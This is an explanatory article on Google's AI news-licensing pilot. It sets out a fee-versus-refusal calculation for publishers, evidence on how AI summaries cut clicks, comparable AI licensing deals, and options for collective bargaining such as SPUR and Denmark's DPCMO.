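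Regulators are more likely to see the contracts, since competition authorities can demand confidential documents. These authorities usually remove prices and other business secrets before publishing a decision, but they could still describe common terms, such as whether most contracts allow training. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary might show that a developer uses licensed material, but it would not necessarily list each publisher or the amount it was paid.

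Lawsuits can reveal more detail. The US government's monopoly case made public Google's internal document on publisher controls, in which one suggestion was a "hard red line", according to techyes. The pilot's contracts could also come up in a case where Google isn't a party. CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026 for allegedly copying its work, Sicurella reported. If CNN argues that the copying harms its licensing business, Perplexity's lawyers could ask to see what Google pays. A judge might let them read the contract but keep it out of the public file. The no-sue clauses make disclosure through a case against Google less likely, at least from publishers in the pilot.

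## Is a publisher better off signing?

Many publishers are probably better off signing in the short term, because refusing could cost them money they already get from Google. Publishers with exclusive or paywalled reporting have the strongest case for refusing, because the rights they give up could be worth more than the fee. No general answer is possible while the contracts are secret, but a publisher with an offer can use its own figures to compare signing with refusing.

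### What belongs in the comparison?

A publisher that signs gets a fee, but loses revenue when readers stop at a preview and gives up rights it could have sold elsewhere. A publisher that refuses keeps those rights but may lose its existing Google income. To compare the two choices, a publisher needs four yearly figures: the fee, the revenue lost to previews, the value of the rights elsewhere, and the Google income at risk.

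The fee is everything Google would pay for the publisher's news under the new contract, minus the cost of supplying a feed.

Lost-visit revenue is the number of visits from pages that show previews, multiplied by the share that previews prevent and by the average earnings per visit. It is negative if the previews bring in more visits than they prevent.

The rights value is what the publisher could earn from its rights after refusing, minus what it could still earn from them after signing. Google's contracts are probably not exclusive, so a newspaper that signs may still be able to license its archive to Amazon, and that income would not count. The rights value does include any higher price that Google might have paid later, and any legal claim the publisher gives up through a no-sue clause.

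For a small newspaper, the rights value may be close to zero because nobody else is buying. According to Ponsford, OpenAI typically signs with one major publisher in each country, and Anthropic had signed no licensing deals by August 2026. Some AI companies also take articles without asking. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) cites an industry executive who had seen AI companies ignore robots.txt and scrape his site more than 12 million times in three months.

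Retained Google income is what Google would keep paying the publisher after a refusal. Signing is the better choice when:

fee − lost-visit revenue − rights value > retained Google income

The break-even fee is therefore the sum of the other three amounts.

### A worked example

Suppose a local newspaper gets 2 million visits a year from its Google News pages and earns $0.02 from an average visit. If the previews prevent 10 per cent of those visits, the newspaper loses 200,000 visits, worth $4,000 a year. These inputs are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with them.

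| Case | Share of visits lost | Earnings per visit | Revenue lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $0.02 | $4,000 |
| Previews replace many visits | 50% | $0.02 | $20,000 |
| Each visit earns more | 10% | $0.10 | $20,000 |
| Both changes | 50% | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| Previews attract readers | 5% gained | $0.02 | $2,000 gained |

At two cents a visit, the newspaper would lose $40,000 if the previews prevented every visit, so rights worth more than that would exceed the loss however readers react. Rights worth $10,000 would exceed the loss as long as the previews prevented less than a quarter of visits.

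The loss is larger if some of the visitors would have subscribed. If one visitor in 5,000 buys a $100 subscription, each visit is worth another two cents, and the loss in the starting case doubles to $8,000. A newspaper that counts only its advertising income would underestimate its loss from the previews.

Now suppose Google offers $50,000 a year, the rights are worth $10,000, and the newspaper gets $40,000 a year from Showcase, which the new fee would replace. After subtracting the value of the rights and the $4,000 in lost visits, signing is worth $36,000. If Google stops the Showcase payment when the newspaper refuses, refusing is worth nothing, so signing is better. If Google keeps paying, refusing is worth $40,000, which is $4,000 more than signing.

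In this example, whether Google ends the Showcase fee changes the result by $40,000, while raising the share of lost visits from 10 to 50 per cent changes it by only $16,000. The newspaper can't be sure the fee will end, because that report rests on an unnamed source. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Ponsford that publishers include Showcase money in their annual plans, and that a publisher who lost it by refusing to sign would probably have to lay off journalists.

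### How much do AI summaries reduce clicks?

No one has published measurements of the pilot's previews. The research from 2025 and 2026 is about Google Search, and most of it finds that people click much less when an AI summary appears.

The polling organisation Pew Research examined nearly 70,000 Google searches that about 900 American adults made over a month in 2025. MediaPost's *Skipping The Deep Dive* reports that when a results page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time and a link inside the summary 1 per cent of the time. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of these pages. Pew found that people clicked an ordinary result 15 per cent of the time when there was no summary. Advanced Web Ranking's July 2026 figures for the top search result show a similar gap.

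Google responded that Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The second objection has some merit, because Pew compared different searches rather than the same searches with and without a summary. Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, such as the boiling point of water, which would get few clicks anyway. Part of the gap in clicks would then come from the questions rather than the summaries. Pew also included searches of every kind, so its figure may not hold for news.

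Authoritas, a search analytics company, gave a higher estimate, calculating that a site ranked first could lose 79 per cent of its traffic from a search if its link appeared below an AI Overview. Google said this analysis also rested on flawed assumptions, and MediaPost could not confirm the figure. Even if the figure is right, it applies only to top-ranked sites whose links appear below an AI Overview. A newspaper's total search traffic would fall by much less if many of the searches that lead readers to it produced no AI Overview.

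Buttle put the overall reduction at 35 to 50 per cent, depending on the study, and wrote that only 5 per cent of searches in AI Mode end with a click to another site. The AI Mode figure matters to a publisher that would opt out of AI Mode if the contract didn't require it to take part. Signing would not cause that loss for a publisher that already appears there.

People report clicking much more than Pew observed. In research described in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never do. Pew's browsing records are better evidence because people may not remember how often they ignored a link.

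If the previews cut clicks by half, as the Search figures might suggest, the newspaper in the example would lose $20,000. The loss may be smaller in Google News because a reader on the newspaper's page has already chosen that publication, and no competing websites appear beside the article. The preview also replaces a headline and perhaps an extract, which already gave the reader some information. But a good preview might be all that some readers want. A publisher could ask Google to run a randomised test on the publisher's pages and share the results before the contract is due for renewal.

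### What have other AI companies paid for news?

The largest reported deals are worth far more than any figure in the example. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Marshall's *Where are Google’s AI licensing deals?* mentions a reported $60 million deal between Google and Reddit, which is a discussion site and not a news publisher.

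These prices can't be used to estimate the pilot's fees because the buyers got different things. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the Amazon deal as covering summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa, as well as training. Google's contracts may or may not include training. The News Corp agreement covers several major newspapers, and its price includes credits that a publisher may value less than cash.

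Publishers also had different alternatives to signing. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI and could credibly threaten to sue another company. A local newspaper usually can't afford a lawsuit, and its news is often easier to replace. A large publisher's fee per article would therefore be a misleading guide to what the local newspaper could charge.

Some companies share revenue by formula instead. ProRata, which builds AI search tools for publishers' websites, pays half of the revenue from each answer to the publishers whose articles contributed to it. ProRata has signed agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, according to the Reuters Institute. A publisher could use the formula to judge whether a revenue split is fair, but half of a small company's advertising revenue could still be less than a modest fixed fee from Google.

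### Why have publishers joined?

CNN gave two reasons for the deal in its announcement, payment and audience. Sam Felix said the deal would open "new pathways for audiences to access CNN's unparalleled journalism", according to Editor and Publisher. Felix also said generative AI had changed how people find information, and that CNN could now use Google's tools to look for new audiences. So far, CNN only hopes the pilot will help it reach them.

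Reach's chief executive, Piers North, suggested that its archives and local knowledge are valuable to AI companies. If he is right, Reach has good reason to license them, but also to hold out for a high price.

One large British publisher, which was more pragmatic, told Ponsford that it was weighing the revenue from the deal against the traffic it was losing to AI Overviews. If those losses would continue whether or not it signs, they shouldn't count against the fee. But they make a publisher need the money more, which may lead it to accept an offer it would once have refused.

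Publishers may also sign to learn what Google is planning. *Journalism Zero* (2025), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center, draws on 34 interviews with people in news and technology between May and October 2024. An executive at a large subscription outlet said that publishers who engage with new technology usually make better decisions than those who ignore it. Interviewees' opinions of AI licensing ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". The interviews predate the pilot, so they are better evidence of general attitudes than of why any particular publisher joined.

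Payment does not give a publisher control over its audience, as Katz pointed out after the CNN deal. If more readers get CNN's reporting through Google's AI features and fewer visit CNN directly, Google will have more bargaining power when the contract ends. CNN could earn more during this contract and still get a worse offer for the next one.

### Does the pilot repeat News Showcase?

Buttle, a consultant who used to work for the Financial Times, argued in December 2025 that Google pays publishers for a product of little value while securing access to articles for the products that matter, Search and AI. He said Google starts with the largest publishers, whose deals set a low norm for everyone else, and then expands only as far as it needs more content. He expected smaller publishers to be "left in the cold". He is now also a project lead at SPUR, a coalition that wants different terms for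 AI licensing.

He would prefer an open marketplace where any publisher could set its prices and get paid each time AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini summarised its work. He worries that under a flat fee, Google keeps all the gains if people use AI much more. In the worked example, the newspaper would still get $50,000 if the number of people reading its overviews grew tenfold.

Showcase's history offers some support for this criticism. Ponsford wrote that Google's payments were most generous in Australia, where lawmakers pressed it hardest. When California considered a law to make platforms pay for news, Google paused Showcase arrangements with publishers there, according to the Tow Center. If Google treats the pilot the same way, publishers could lose their fees once the threat of regulation passes.

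The publishers announced in October 2026 are a partial test of Buttle's prediction that smaller publishers would be left out. 石井's list includes Oil City News and the Texas Tribune, neither of which is a large national publisher. Google admitted them within ten months of Buttle's article, so he was too pessimistic about at least some smaller publishers. Still, Google has announced its partners in the order he described, with mostly national titles first and more local ones later. Four local or regional names are also too few to show whether most small publishers will get an offer, and Google has not broken down its total of 400 by size.

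Their admission to the pilot isn't evidence for or against the claim about a low norm for fees. Oil City News could have negotiated a fee that suits its business, or accepted a rate that Google had already settled with bigger publishers. The take-it-or-leave-it offers reported in Britain make the second more likely there, but nobody has published a small participant's fee anywhere.

Google has also tested alternatives to flat fees. In a June 2026 policy paper described by Brooker, it said it was exploring "value-exchange models" and testing partnerships with websites that make AI answers fresher and more accurate. Its AI contribution pilot, which pays by measured contribution, is closer to Buttle's marketplace, but Google sets the price and some sites have earned very little.

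### Could publishers get more by bargaining together?

An adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that "there is no upside to saying no" and described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both stayed silent than if both testified. Publishers might get a better price if they all refused, but each fears that if it refuses, its competitors will take the cash and the remaining traffic.

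The dilemma is harder to escape if Google would pay a publisher more for signing alone than for holding out with the others. Suppose two newspapers cover the same county and Google offers each $50,000. If both refuse, it raises its offer to $80,000 each. If only one refuses, that newspaper gets nothing. Neither has a reason to accept the first offer if it trusts the other to refuse. But if Google would pay $90,000 to whichever newspaper signed alone, each would be tempted to sign even if it trusted the other to refuse. They would then need a binding agreement to hold out together, which could raise problems under competition law.

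SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, is the best-known attempt at cooperation. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched it in February 2026. It now has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Granger (2026) reported in *AI doesn't adhere to borders* that the members who joined in October range from the New York Times to Blog Preston, an independent local site in England.

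SPUR is developing a shared framework for licences, as well as technical standards for tracking how AI companies use articles. It does not negotiate or sell licences for its members, who can make their own deals. The Guardian and the Financial Times founded the coalition and also joined Google's pilot. Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google partnerships manager, sees potential in SPUR but told Ponsford he doubts that AI companies will agree to share usage data.

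A collective management organisation negotiates for all its members, collects the money and divides it among them, as similar bodies have long done for musicians. The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, wants to sell AI companies access to all its members' work for a single price. When the Reuters Institute described it, the collective had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, but its licence was not yet active.

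Denmark has the most experience with this approach. Its collective organisation, DPCMO, dates from 2021 and represents almost the entire Danish news industry. It has interim agreements with Google and other search engines for extracts in search results, but still disagrees with Google about the final price. It had no deals with most major AI developers, and no Danish news organisation had one with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said OpenAI and Google did not dispute that they had trained on Danish articles but would not pay. In February 2026, DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. Danish publishers have stayed united, but they have gone without the income that some publishers elsewhere get from individual deals.

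If the local newspaper thinks a collective licence has a one-in-three chance of paying it $30,000 a year, it could count that chance as worth about $10,000 a year, or less if the money would take years to arrive. It should subtract that amount from the value of signing with Google only if Google's contract would keep it out of the collective deal. Chinnappa thinks publishers can sign with Google and also join a collective deal. To do both, the newspaper needs a contract with Google that lets it withdraw the rights the collective wants to sell.
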